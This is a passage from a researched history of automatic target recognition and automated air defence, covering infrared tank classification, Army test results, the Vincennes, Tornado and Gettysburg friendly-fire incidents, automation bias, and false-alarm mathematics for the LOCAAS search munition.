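Once the software has classified the objects, it can rank them. Bhanu describes a stored list of priorities based on the type of target and the probability that the classification is correct.

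Bhanu points out that developers had achieved their good classification results on very limited sets of images, without an enemy trying to deceive the software. In practice the systems had been only partly successful and had produced many false alarms. He blames target signatures that varied, clutter shaped like targets, and software that did not use helpful information such as distance and context.

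In one of his examples, a detector had marked many objects in an aerial image, of which only three were real targets. Adding a contextual rule, that targets would be "along the road side", picked out the right three. The rule worked because somebody knew where to expect the vehicles in that scene. On another day, the same rule would discard a tank in a field and keep a farmer's lorry on the verge.

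### Why a tank's heat pattern changes

A tank's heat pattern changes with how it has recently been used, which makes the tank harder to recognise. A running engine heats the rear deck and exhaust, driving heats the tracks and wheels through friction, and firing heats the gun barrel. These parts cool at different rates, so a tank that has just stopped has a different pattern from one that has been idling for an hour or parked overnight.

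The sun heats whichever side of a vehicle faces it, as well as rocks and walls. Rain cools these surfaces and makes their temperatures more alike. Fog and low cloud absorb some of the radiation before it reaches the sensor. The Office of Technology Assessment expected this to be a particular problem for the larger submunitions, because they would start searching from about a kilometre up and low cloud is frequent in central Europe.

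The viewing angle determines which hot parts are visible. A sensor has a clear view of the engine deck from above, but the hull may hide it from the front.

Crews can deliberately change the pattern. Soviet troops practised covering vehicles with nets or fresh branches, and Soviet tanks had features that reduced their heat. A decoy could also imitate an engine's heat. The Office of Technology Assessment cites an Army laboratory's estimate that a convincing decoy would need about a kilowatt, which a small propane bottle could supply for several hours.

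How hard it is to recognise a tank depends as much on the background as on the tank. In their 1997 review of ten years of Army laboratory work, Ratches and colleagues give the example of the American desert, where cacti look like people in infrared but very little looks like a vehicle. A desert is thus one of the easiest places to search for tanks, and DARPA held the final Assault Breaker tests in the New Mexico desert.

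### Templates, statistics and models

Developers tried several ways of coping with all this variation, and each depended on a different assumption.

**Template matching** usually scores each stored picture by its mean squared difference from the patch,

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - t_i)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the patch, $t_i$ is its brightness in the template and $n$ is the number of pixels. The template with the lowest $D$ wins. The method assumes that the library holds a picture close to the one the camera is taking now. Eight types of vehicle, each seen from every ten degrees around the compass, require 288 templates. With four heat patterns and eight turret positions, the number rises to 9,216, and that is for one camera height and no camouflage.

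The target must also cover enough pixels. Licata (2000), in *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) Beyond the Year 2000*, placed a white square in an image of 256 by 256 random black and white pixels and searched for it with a matching template. The square had to be at least six pixels wide to score better than the best accidental match. If black and white are equally likely, a white square four pixels wide appears by chance once in $2^{16}$, or 65,536, positions. The image has about 64,000 positions for such a square, so noise alone should produce about one perfect copy.

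**Statistical classification** replaces the picture with features, as in the meadow example, and works out which type most probably produced them. For a choice between a tank and a truck, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{tank}\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid\text{tank})\,P(\text{tank})}{p(x\mid\text{tank})\,P(\text{tank})+p(x\mid\text{truck})\,P(\text{truck})}$$

Here $x$ stands for the measured features, $p(x\mid\text{tank})$ for how often tanks produce them, and $P(\text{tank})$ for the share of tanks among the vehicles present. Suppose tanks produce a certain shape three times as often as trucks do. An object with that shape has a 75 per cent probability of being a tank if there are equal numbers of both, but only 25 per cent if there are nine trucks for every tank.

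The method therefore assumes that developers know roughly what mix of vehicles to expect. Bhanu says they chose the number of training examples of each type to match the mix they thought most likely in practice. The method also assumes that the training images resemble the battlefield, and that examples of one type have similar features, clearly different from those of other types. Bhanu thought developers needed between 10 and 200 examples for each type, viewing angle and scenario.

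**Model-based recognition**, as Dudgeon and Lacoss describe it in their 1993 overview, looks for the parts of a vehicle. From the sensor data, the software forms a short list of hypotheses, each giving a type of target, its distance and the direction it faces. For each hypothesis, it predicts where certain corners, edges and bright points should appear and checks the image for them. If a bush hides the front of a tank, the software can still find the turret and rear wheels in the right places relative to each other, whereas a single ratio computed from the whole outline would be wrong.

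This approach assumes that the short list includes the correct answer, that the model predicts the vehicle's appearance well, and that the image is sharp enough to show the parts. Bhanu gives an example, for targets only 100 to 500 metres away, in which software fits circles to the edges of a tank and classifies it by the size and spacing of its wheels. At longer distances the wheels blur together, leaving little detail for the method to use.

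Dudgeon and Lacoss saw the number of competing approaches as a sign that none was yet satisfactory, and they expected the best systems to combine several. DARPA found model-based recognition promising enough to use in the MSTAR radar programme of the mid-1990s. Neural networks, which use examples to learn which differences matter, were still a research subject.

### What the Army measured

From the early 1980s the US Army tested more than 75 recognition systems, many of them at its night-vision laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. The laboratory used a 1:400 scale model landscape. Staff painted the miniature vehicles, rocks and trees by hand so that an ordinary television camera, with black and white reversed, produced something like an infrared image. They could then test systems built years apart on the same scene.

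Ratches and colleagues report that software performed as well on these pictures as on real infrared images of equivalent scenes, which makes the model more credible. But the laboratory intended it for comparing systems with each other, and it could show only the conditions that someone had thought to paint.

The statistical classifiers of the early 1980s detected at most 70 per cent of targets in low clutter. When they had to sort vehicles into tanks, armoured personnel carriers and trucks, they did little better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. They produced so many false alarms that the laboratory left clutter out of its 1984 and 1986 tests.

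Template matchers, which the laboratory began testing in 1988, detected about 80 per cent of targets in low to medium clutter and were much better at telling the types apart. They still raised many false alarms.

The laboratory also measured how much a target had to stand out to be detected, dividing the difference in brightness between target and background by the sensor's noise. In tests of eight systems, detection rose steeply until this ratio reached about five and then levelled off. The warm patch in the meadow, with a difference of 30 and a noise level of, say, 5, would have a ratio of 6, just above that point. The reviewers could not explain why such different methods levelled off at the same ratio. Some systems detected fainter targets, but only because their developers had lowered the threshold and accepted more false alarms.

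Clutter reduced the highest detection rate by up to 40 per cent in tests of one modern template matcher. In high clutter, performance fell at high resolution as well as at low resolution, because the software confused the edges of the target with those of objects beside it.

In the most useful test, software and human observers examined the same images, which had fairly little clutter. The table shows the average results. The last two rows count only targets that the software or the observer had detected.

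| | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 69% | 68% |
| False alarms per square degree of view | 8.2 | 0.23 |
| Correct type, out of three | 71% | 66% |
| Correct type, out of eight | 29% | 59% |

The software was as good as the people at detection, but it raised far more false alarms. In a view three degrees wide and two degrees high, their false-alarm rates would give about 49 for the software and between one and two for a person.

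The number of possible types also made a large difference. With eight to choose from, the software would on average have found and correctly named about 20 vehicles out of 100, and people about 40. The software made some serious mistakes, such as labelling an M1 tank as a truck or a light wheeled vehicle 24 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people. People had most trouble with the M163, an anti-aircraft gun on the hull of a personnel carrier, which they often took for another tracked vehicle. The reviewers suggested that software and people might be using different features.

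Combining sensors helped more than any change of method the review describes. In flights over a desert, adding a radar or a laser scanner to an infrared camera cut false alarms by almost a factor of ten. False alarms also fell sharply in flights over farmland and woods. A sunlit rock may be as warm as a tank, but it is unlikely to have the same radar echo. Cutting the rate in the table tenfold would still leave the software with more than three times as many false alarms as people, though the two tests are not directly comparable.

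### Why it did not become a product

In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment found that no automatic recogniser had been reliable enough to justify buying it for a missile. The task was easier in LANTIRN, an infrared targeting system for fighter aircraft, because the pilot would still decide whether to fire. Even so, LANTIRN seemed likely to lose its recogniser because of continuing problems.

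Looking back on the field in a NATO lecture in 2000, the engineer Licata thought that efforts to sell target recognition to missile developers had largely failed. He reported a growing view that recent systems had not lived up to their developers' claims in realistic tests. He blamed the way people organised the work. Specialists kept inventing new algorithms, but too few engineers worked out what a customer needed and how to test for it. Developers also treated the recogniser as a separate box to attach to somebody else's sensor, and then required that sensor to deliver perfect images.

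He expressed the difficulty as a product of four probabilities:

$$P = P_{\text{target}} \times P_{\text{image}} \times P_{\text{planning}} \times P_{\text{operator}}$$

Licata's formula estimates the chance that a weapon will acquire its target by multiplying the probabilities that the target is one the designers allowed for, that the image is good enough, that the information used to plan the attack is still current, and that the operator uses the system correctly. If each probability is 90 per cent, the weapon acquires its target only 66 per cent of the time. Licata acknowledged that he had not proved the formula and that the four factors affect one another, so multiplying them gives only a rough estimate. The calculation still shows how a recogniser that works well in a laboratory can perform poorly in the field.

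Ratches and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the science. Nobody could describe a scene mathematically and predict from the description how well a recogniser would do, so developers worked by trial and error. The comparison with people partly supports this explanation, because people given the same images as the software raised far fewer false alarms. The software was failing to use information already in the images, so better images or better management alone could not have closed the gap.

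The reviewers were less convincing about computers. They thought the field needed new ideas more than much greater processing power, but neural networks later required both.

Licata expected armies to use automatic recognition first against large fixed targets such as buildings and bridges. Planners can photograph a bridge in advance, and satellite navigation gives the missile's position and direction of approach, so the software has far fewer possibilities to check. Tanks move and hide behind hills, and different types share many parts, so they may be impossible to tell apart if only the tracks and lower hull are visible.

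### Aided recognition

In 1986, Bhanu presented automatic recognition as a way to remove people from target acquisition, arguing that a system with a person in the loop was generally slow, unreliable and vulnerable. In 1997, Ratches and colleagues called acceptable autonomous operation "still an unattainable goal". The Army's laboratories had mostly been working on aided target recognition, a more modest aim.

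In an aided system, the software searches the image, draws a box around anything that may be a target and labels it, for example as a tank. A person confirms or rejects the label and makes the engagement decision. Bhanu mentions that such software was earlier called an "autocuer", because it cues the observer where to look.

This division of work suited the test results. The software found about as many targets as people did, often many times faster, and it did not get tired. People were much better at rejecting false alarms, provided there were not too many. At the average rate in the Army's comparison, a soldier would have had to dismiss dozens of false alarms in a single view. Ratches and colleagues therefore judged the technology useful only for some scenes with low to medium clutter and few possible types of target.

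People confirming a target could also be wrong. In the Army's test, observers choosing among eight vehicle types picked the wrong one 41 per cent of the time, and the reviewers cite the friendly-fire incidents of the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that soldiers needed a more reliable way to identify vehicles. Software that searched for vehicles should have given soldiers more time to look at each one, but in 1997 the Army still had no formal measure of how much such software helped.

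## Air defence that identifies threats while people approve, 1980 to 2003

In 1980, while the US Army was still trying to get software to tell a tank from a truck, the US Navy began using the Phalanx, a gun that could open fire on its own to protect ships from missiles. Larger air defence systems soon had automatic modes too. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that armed forces intend such systems to fire without approval only when people have too little time to respond.

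A missile skimming the sea leaves very little time. The curve of the earth hides it from a ship's radar until the distance between them, in kilometres, falls to about

$$d = 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_r}+\sqrt{h_m}\right)$$

where $h_r$ is the height of the radar and $h_m$ the height of the missile, both in metres. For a radar 16 metres above the water and a missile at 4 metres, the distance is about 25 kilometres. At 600 miles an hour, the missile covers that in about 90 seconds. In that time the crew have to notice the echo, work out what it is and fire, and their own missile has to fly out to meet it. A crew that notices the echo only at five kilometres has less than 20 seconds.

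Incoming missiles are also easier to recognise than tanks. Radar measures speed and course directly, and very few other objects fly low and fast straight at a ship, so the software doesn't need a picture of the missile or a library of viewing angles. But a friendly jet returning home also flies fast towards the ships and batteries that protect its base, and its speed and course don't show that it is friendly.

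### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx combines two radars and a rapid-fire gun on one mount. One radar searches for approaching objects, and the software checks whether each is moving fast enough to be a missile and whether its course could hit the ship. It does not check whether the object is friendly. In automatic mode, the gun fires at anything that meets these criteria and comes within about a mile. The second radar tracks both the target and the bullets, so the software can correct the aim.

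Aegis, which the US Navy introduced on its cruisers in 1983, protects a whole group of ships with long-range missiles. Its radar tracks many aircraft and missiles at once, and its computers number each track and apply rules that the crew has chosen. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes a rule used on the cruiser *Vincennes*. The software would label an unidentified track "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 nautical miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at between 1,150 and 2,200 knots. No airliner that the crew knew of in the Gulf flew that high or that fast, so the rule posed little risk to airliners. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, stressed that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

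Patriot, the US Army's equivalent on land, classifies tracks mainly by their flight path. A ballistic missile follows a predictable arc once its engine stops, so the software can estimate where it will land. In the 2003 Iraq war, crews did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Patriot also checks for anti-radiation missiles, which would home in on its radar.

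The names and details of the modes differ between systems, but the division of work is roughly as follows.

| Mode | What the software does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects and displays the data | Identifies the target, assigns a weapon and fires |
| Semi-automatic | Classifies tracks, ranks them and prepares the shot | Approves each shot |
| Automatic | Classifies tracks and fires at those that meet the rules | Sets the rules beforehand, watches and can stop the firing |

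A crew can also combine settings. On the day *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, one of its two Phalanx guns was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, so it could track a target but not shoot.

### Friend-or-foe signals

Crews use identification friend or foe (IFF) to avoid shooting at their own side. A ship or battery sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. IFF Modes I and II carry unencrypted military codes, Mode III serves both civil and military aircraft, and Mode IV is encrypted.

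A correct Mode IV reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the aircraft may be an airliner without military equipment or a friendly jet with a broken transponder. The other modes can make an enemy look harmless or a harmless aircraft look hostile. An enemy pilot can use Mode III as easily as an airline pilot can, and the *Vincennes* investigators called it the least reliable of all.

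### Iran Air 655, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Seven minutes later the cruiser hit it with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could compare the crew's memories with the radar data on the ship's tapes. The table lists the main differences that the U.S. Department of Defense published.

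| | What Aegis recorded | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, from 7,000 feet at 29 nautical miles to nearly 13,000 feet at 10 | Descending in the last part of the approach, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | 385 knots at launch | About 445 knots |
| Transponder | A Mode III code only | Also a Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The misidentification began with a transponder check. Soon after the Airbus took off, an operator selected it and queried it with a separate device, which accepted replies only from a set distance. He had to adjust that distance by hand as the aircraft moved, but he left it set to Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Radio signals travelled unusually far that day, so the Mode II code he received may have come from a military aircraft on the runway. He announced a possible F-14, and another crew member added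 that label to the track on a large screen. The Aegis computer itself never linked the code to the Airbus.

One officer told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate *Sides*, 18 nautical miles away, an officer judged that the same aircraft was no threat to his ship. He had considered the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and the absence of radar emissions, and had noted the aircraft's height of 11,000 feet.

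The error about height came later. From about 15 nautical miles, the sailor who relayed information about air tracks called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts the data to fit. The investigators also thought he might have read out the distance, which was falling, and that others mistook it for the height. Several of the crew remembered 7,800 feet, but the Airbus did not descend to that height until about half a minute after the missiles hit it.

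Rogers could have checked the aircraft's live height, but only on small readouts at the consoles, because the large screens in front of him could not show it. He was also directing the battle with the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment across the room. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, he decided to fire.

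### Why approval did not prevent the error

Several people were involved in approving the shot, but none of them made an independent check. Rogers was fully in the loop. He asked his superior for permission to fire, let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had planned to shoot, and turned the firing key himself. The officer advising him on air threats had a console that showed the aircraft's correct altitude, but passed on the wrong one without looking. Rogers's superior, on another ship, approved based on what *Vincennes* had reported and had no time to verify it.

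Much of the accurate information also did little to distinguish a fighter from an airliner. The aircraft had come from an airport with fighters, was flying towards the ship and had not answered any warnings. But *Vincennes* was within about a mile of the centre line of the airway, so an airliner on that route would also fly towards the ship. The investigators thought the pilots were probably too busy during the climb to monitor the distress frequency. They also criticised the Navy's warnings for not making clear which aircraft they were meant for.

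The airliner already had the label "unknown assumed enemy" before anyone mentioned an F-14. Local orders required American ships to give that label to every track that originated in Iran. This human policy, entered into the system, meant that the airliner was presumed hostile until shown otherwise. General George Crist, the regional commander, ordered a correction after the inquiry.

The senior officers disagreed about how much the later mistakes mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. Crist wrote that the false report of a descent may have been "pivotal". Crowe doubted it, arguing that even without the F-14 label the aircraft would have been an unidentified contact that ignored warnings, and that an attacker could have struck from the aircraft's actual height. It is impossible to tell from the recordings what Rogers would have done,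 but they show that better radar data alone would not have been enough, because the crew already had correct data and relied on other information instead.

Rogers also had a recent example of the opposite mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate *Stark*, whose crew never fired back, and 37 sailors died. The inquiry listed that attack among the influences on Rogers's decision to fire, which it found "prudent". It placed part of the responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly over a battle, and also recorded that *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters during the fight with the gunboats.

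The first public account repeated the crew's errors. Crowe described the Airbus as diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci later promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, the newspaper reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

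### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The crew of *Vincennes* made a mistake even though the computer had the right data, but in Kuwait in March 2003 a Patriot crew accepted an incorrect classification from the computer.

A British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base when a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew checked for a friend-or-foe reply, received none and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

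The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The software identified these missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a friend-or-foe reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile in the world, and the Tornado's descent happened to meet them. The British board of inquiry thought the Army should have set much tighter criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

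Both friend-or-foe checks that might have saved the Tornado failed. Its encrypted Mode IV transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The ground crew had tested the transponder successfully before take-off. The Tornado could also have replied in Mode I, which all coalition aircraft used, but the battery did not have the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through another battery.

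The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. The British summary calls them fully trained, and both descriptions may be true. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had focused on recognising general types of threat rather than spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed.

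The American inquiry put more weight on the transponder. In DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributes the misidentification to the transponder's failure and says the crew followed the rules of engagement. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot or the way the Army used it. The British account is more convincing, because a transponder failure is predictable and should not be enough for Patriot to classify an aircraft as a missile.

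On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two batteries had mistaken his jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Investigators found that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but their public summary did not explain the misidentification. There is much less evidence about this case than about the Tornado, including about how far the software or its operators were to blame.

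### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found three weaknesses behind the incidents.

Mode IV had "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown the same problem before the war, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air defence units also shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Patriot operated largely automatically, and its crews were trained to trust the software. This design made sense against a heavy missile attack, but in this war nearly everything in the air was friendly.

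In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. That is only about one error per 20,000 sorties, but nearly one in five of these 11 targets was friendly. When real targets are rare, a large share of warnings can be wrong, as with a few tanks among many trucks.

The panel recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. But the crew of *Vincennes* had plenty of control and still fired at an airliner, so this may not be enough. Operators can correct a wrong classification only if they have time to question it and information from another source. The isolated battery in Kuwait had very little of either. The panel's other proposals, to repair Mode IV and improve the shared air picture, therefore look at least as important.

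### Automation bias

People who work with a usually reliable automated system tend to rely on it instead of checking for themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or to follow a recommendation that other evidence shows is wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both effects in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Half the students also had an automated aid that alerted them when a gauge needed a response. The gauges were always right, but the aid failed to report six events and gave wrong advice about six others.

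Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students with only the gauges missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two thirds of the time, although the gauges showed it was wrong. These were students in a laboratory, without long training and with nothing at stake, so the percentages don't apply to a missile crew. But the experiment shows that giving people an aid can make them worse at noticing events the aid fails to report.

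The Tornado case resembles the experiment in that the Patriot crew followed a wrong classification from a system they had learned to trust. But the students had reliable gauges to check. The Patriot crew checked for a friend-or-foe reply, and the lack of one seemed to confirm the classification. Automation bias may explain why they didn't wait, but even a more sceptical crew would have lacked good evidence that the track was a Tornado.

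It explains even less about *Vincennes*. There the crew believed each other's spoken reports over their console readings, so more trust in the system's data might have helped. A general instruction to trust the system more, or to trust it less, will prevent one of these accidents but make the other more likely, so operators need to know when the system is likely to be wrong.

### Attacks that leave no time to check

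Removing automatic modes would also lead to deaths. In 2003, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. If each crew had waited to confirm every track through headquarters, some might have fired too late.

In January 2024 the American destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a missile that the Houthi movement had fired from Yemen, after it had come within about a mile. At 600 miles an hour, a missile covers a mile in six seconds. Nobody can investigate a track in that time, so the crew must either let the gun fire or accept a probable hit.

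The case for automatic fire is strongest for Phalanx, which shoots at objects that are very close to the ship and about to hit it. It is weaker for long-range missiles, whose targets may be airliners or friendly jets many miles away. The Patriot crew had only a minute to decide, but the British board thought that using more of it would probably have saved the Tornado.

### The Red Sea, December 2024

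Twenty years after the panel's report, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* made a very similar mistake. On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, during a Houthi drone and missile attack, they fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. One crew ejected before a missile hit their jet. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

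The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown" and that the crew believed they were anti-ship missiles. The friend-or-foe system had been failing for weeks, and so had Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The crew on duty did not know the friend-or-foe system was down. After the first report that the ship was firing on its own side, the strike group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

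TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives more reasons why the crew had so little to check against. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. The U.S. Navy summary emphasises this lack of joint training and the crew's failure to challenge each other's decisions.

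Investigators judged the captain more harshly than earlier investigators had judged Rogers. They called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", given everything he could have known, but accepted that earlier decisions, some made by other people, had constrained him. The Navy had already removed him from command.

The Navy also found that the friend-or-foe software problem affected Aegis ships across the fleet. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults and had started 15 training initiatives. More than 30 of its warships had by then taken part in the fighting, which exposed faults that years of exercises had not. Faster software updates are an improvement on 2003, when the panel found that a known weakness in Mode IV had not been repaired. But the repairs were still under way, and they address known faults. A crew also needs to know at once when its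 identification equipment has stopped working, and neither the Tornado's crew nor the sailors on *Gettysburg* did.

Misidentification also remains a danger between aircraft. On 4 December 2026, a US aircraft brought down an American F-16 in the Middle East, and the F-16's pilot ejected. Phillips (2026) reports in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* that the military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting".

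## Search munitions and the arithmetic of false alarms, 1990s and 2000s

Patriot crews can fire at a ballistic missile only after launch. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft also tried to destroy Iraq's mobile Scud launchers on the ground, but the launchers came out of hiding only long enough to fire. Barry Watts writes in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (2007), a history for the Washington defence think tank CSBA, that aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 100 launchers, probably four times as many as Iraq owned. Researchers later could not confirm that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed any.

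One possible solution was to release many small munitions over a wide area to search for the launchers autonomously. The US Air Force explored this idea with the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS).

### LOCAAS

LOCAAS, built by Lockheed Martin, weighed about 45 kilograms and was less than 80 centimetres long. It had flip-out wings and a small jet engine, and could search a chosen area for about 30 minutes from a height of 230 metres (Parsch, 2006, *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*). Its seeker scanned the ground with a laser to build a three-dimensional picture, which the software compared with stored target shapes. A laser measures shape directly, so the heat patterns that had confused infrared systems mattered much less. The warhead could produce a single slug, a rod or a spray of fragments, depending on how hard the target was.

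The work began in 1990 with an unpowered version. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that, on its third and last flight, the munition was released from a Cessna 1.8 kilometres away and picked out a Scud launcher from an array of tank targets. This was a good result, but the munition had very little ground to search.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) wanted much more from the powered version, which it presented to companies at its *LOCAAS Industry Day* (1998). The slide *ATD Objectives* gives a search rate of four square kilometres a minute and a total search area of 50 square kilometres, which would take twelve and a half minutes to cover. Another slide, *LOCAAS Evolution Continued*, lists advanced recognition software as a requirement, to limit false alarms during such a wide search.

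The laboratory planned three guided flights to prove the concept. In two of them, according to AFRL's *ATD Success*, the munition had to find a Scud launcher among "confusers", or similar-looking objects, once with a missile on the launcher and once without. Parsch writes that the first complete test, in which the munition searched for and destroyed a target on its own, took place in March 2003.

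### One shot among many look-alikes

A search munition usually flies at the first object its software accepts. An observer who mistakes a barn for a tank can look again, but a single false alarm destroys the munition and ends its search, even though the real target may be a kilometre further on.

David Jacques, an Air Force officer who had managed a demonstration programme for a munition of this kind, worked out the consequences. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, considers one munition looking for one target. The result depends on three quantities:

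- $A$ is the search area in square kilometres.
- $p$ is the chance that the software recognises the target when the seeker sees it.
- $h$ is the number of look-alikes per square kilometre multiplied by the chance of mistaking each one for the target.

By the time the munition has searched an area $a$, it would have met, on average, $ha$ look-alikes that its software accepts. If the area is divided into $n$ small patches, each has a chance of about $ha/n$ of containing such a look-alike, so the chance that the munition has met none is $(1-ha/n)^n$. This approaches $e^{-ha}$ as the patches get smaller.

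The target is equally likely to be anywhere, so the munition may reach it at the start of the search, at the end or at any point between. The chance that the munition gets that far is therefore the average of $e^{-ha}$ over the whole search:

$$\frac{1}{A}\int_0^A e^{-ha}\,da = \frac{1-e^{-hA}}{hA}$$

It must then recognise the target, so

$$P(\text{right target}) = p\,\frac{1-e^{-hA}}{hA}$$

Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, add the chance of attacking a wrong object. The munition finishes its search without attacking anything only if it fails to recognise the target and also rejects every look-alike. In all remaining cases it attacks something else:

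$$P(\text{wrong object}) = 1 - P(\text{right target}) - (1-p)\,e^{-hA}$$

In an invented example, the software recognises the target 90 per cent of the time and mistakes 2 per cent of look-alikes for targets. There are two look-alikes per square kilometre, so $h$ is 0.04 per square kilometre.

| Search area | Attacks the right target | Attacks a wrong object | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 square kilometre | 88% | 2% | 10% |
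| 10 square kilometres | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| 50 square kilometres | 39% | 60% | 1% |

The 50 square kilometres planned for LOCAAS to search contain about 100 look-alikes. Software that correctly rejects 98 per cent of them would still accept two on average, so it sends the munition to a wrong object more often than to the target. The chance of destroying the target is lower than the chance of attacking it, because the munition can miss or the warhead can fail.

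Jacques used the same 50 square kilometres in his example and found that success fell rapidly once $h$ exceeded about 0.01. He wrote that earlier analyses had shown that the rate of false attacks was the most critical factor for such munitions. The rate depends on the place as well as the software, and he expected it to be much lower in a search for a Scud launcher in a desert than in one for a command van near a motorway junction.

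### Why a smaller search area helps so much

Even if the software in the example recognised the target every time, the chance of a correct attack over 50 square kilometres would rise only from 39 to 43 per cent, and the munition would still usually hit something else first.

Reducing misjudgements helps more. If the software misjudged 1 per cent of look-alikes instead of 2, the chance of a correct attack would rise to 57 per cent. A commander who knew which half of the area held the target would get the same improvement with the old software, because the formula contains $h$ and $A$ only as a product. Cutting the area from 50 square kilometres to one has the same effect as cutting misjudgements from one in 50 look-alikes to one in 2,500.

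This works only if the target is in the smaller area. If a commander picks one of the 50 square kilometres at random, the target has a 2 per cent chance of being there. The munition will attack a wrong object about 4 per cent of the time and almost always find nothing. A small area therefore limits wrong attacks even when the commander knows very little, but the munition is unlikely to find the target unless somebody first works out roughly where it is.

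Engineers can also reduce misjudgements by raising the match threshold, but the munition then misses more real targets. Kish and colleagues calculated this trade-off for a search that meets 25 look-alikes on average. With the threshold that gave the most correct attacks, the munition attacked the target in 54 per cent of flights and a wrong object in 32 per cent. When they capped wrong attacks at 20 per cent, correct attacks fell only to 48 per cent, though the munition then failed to attack its target in more than half of its flights.

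They also let the munition change its threshold in flight. Without a cap on wrong attacks, the best plan was to become less selective towards the end of the search, because the munition would soon be lost anyway. They call this tactic "go for broke". It makes sense if the only aim is to destroy targets, but it puts people living at the far end of the search area at greater risk. The gain was small, at most 3.4 per cent over the best fixed threshold.

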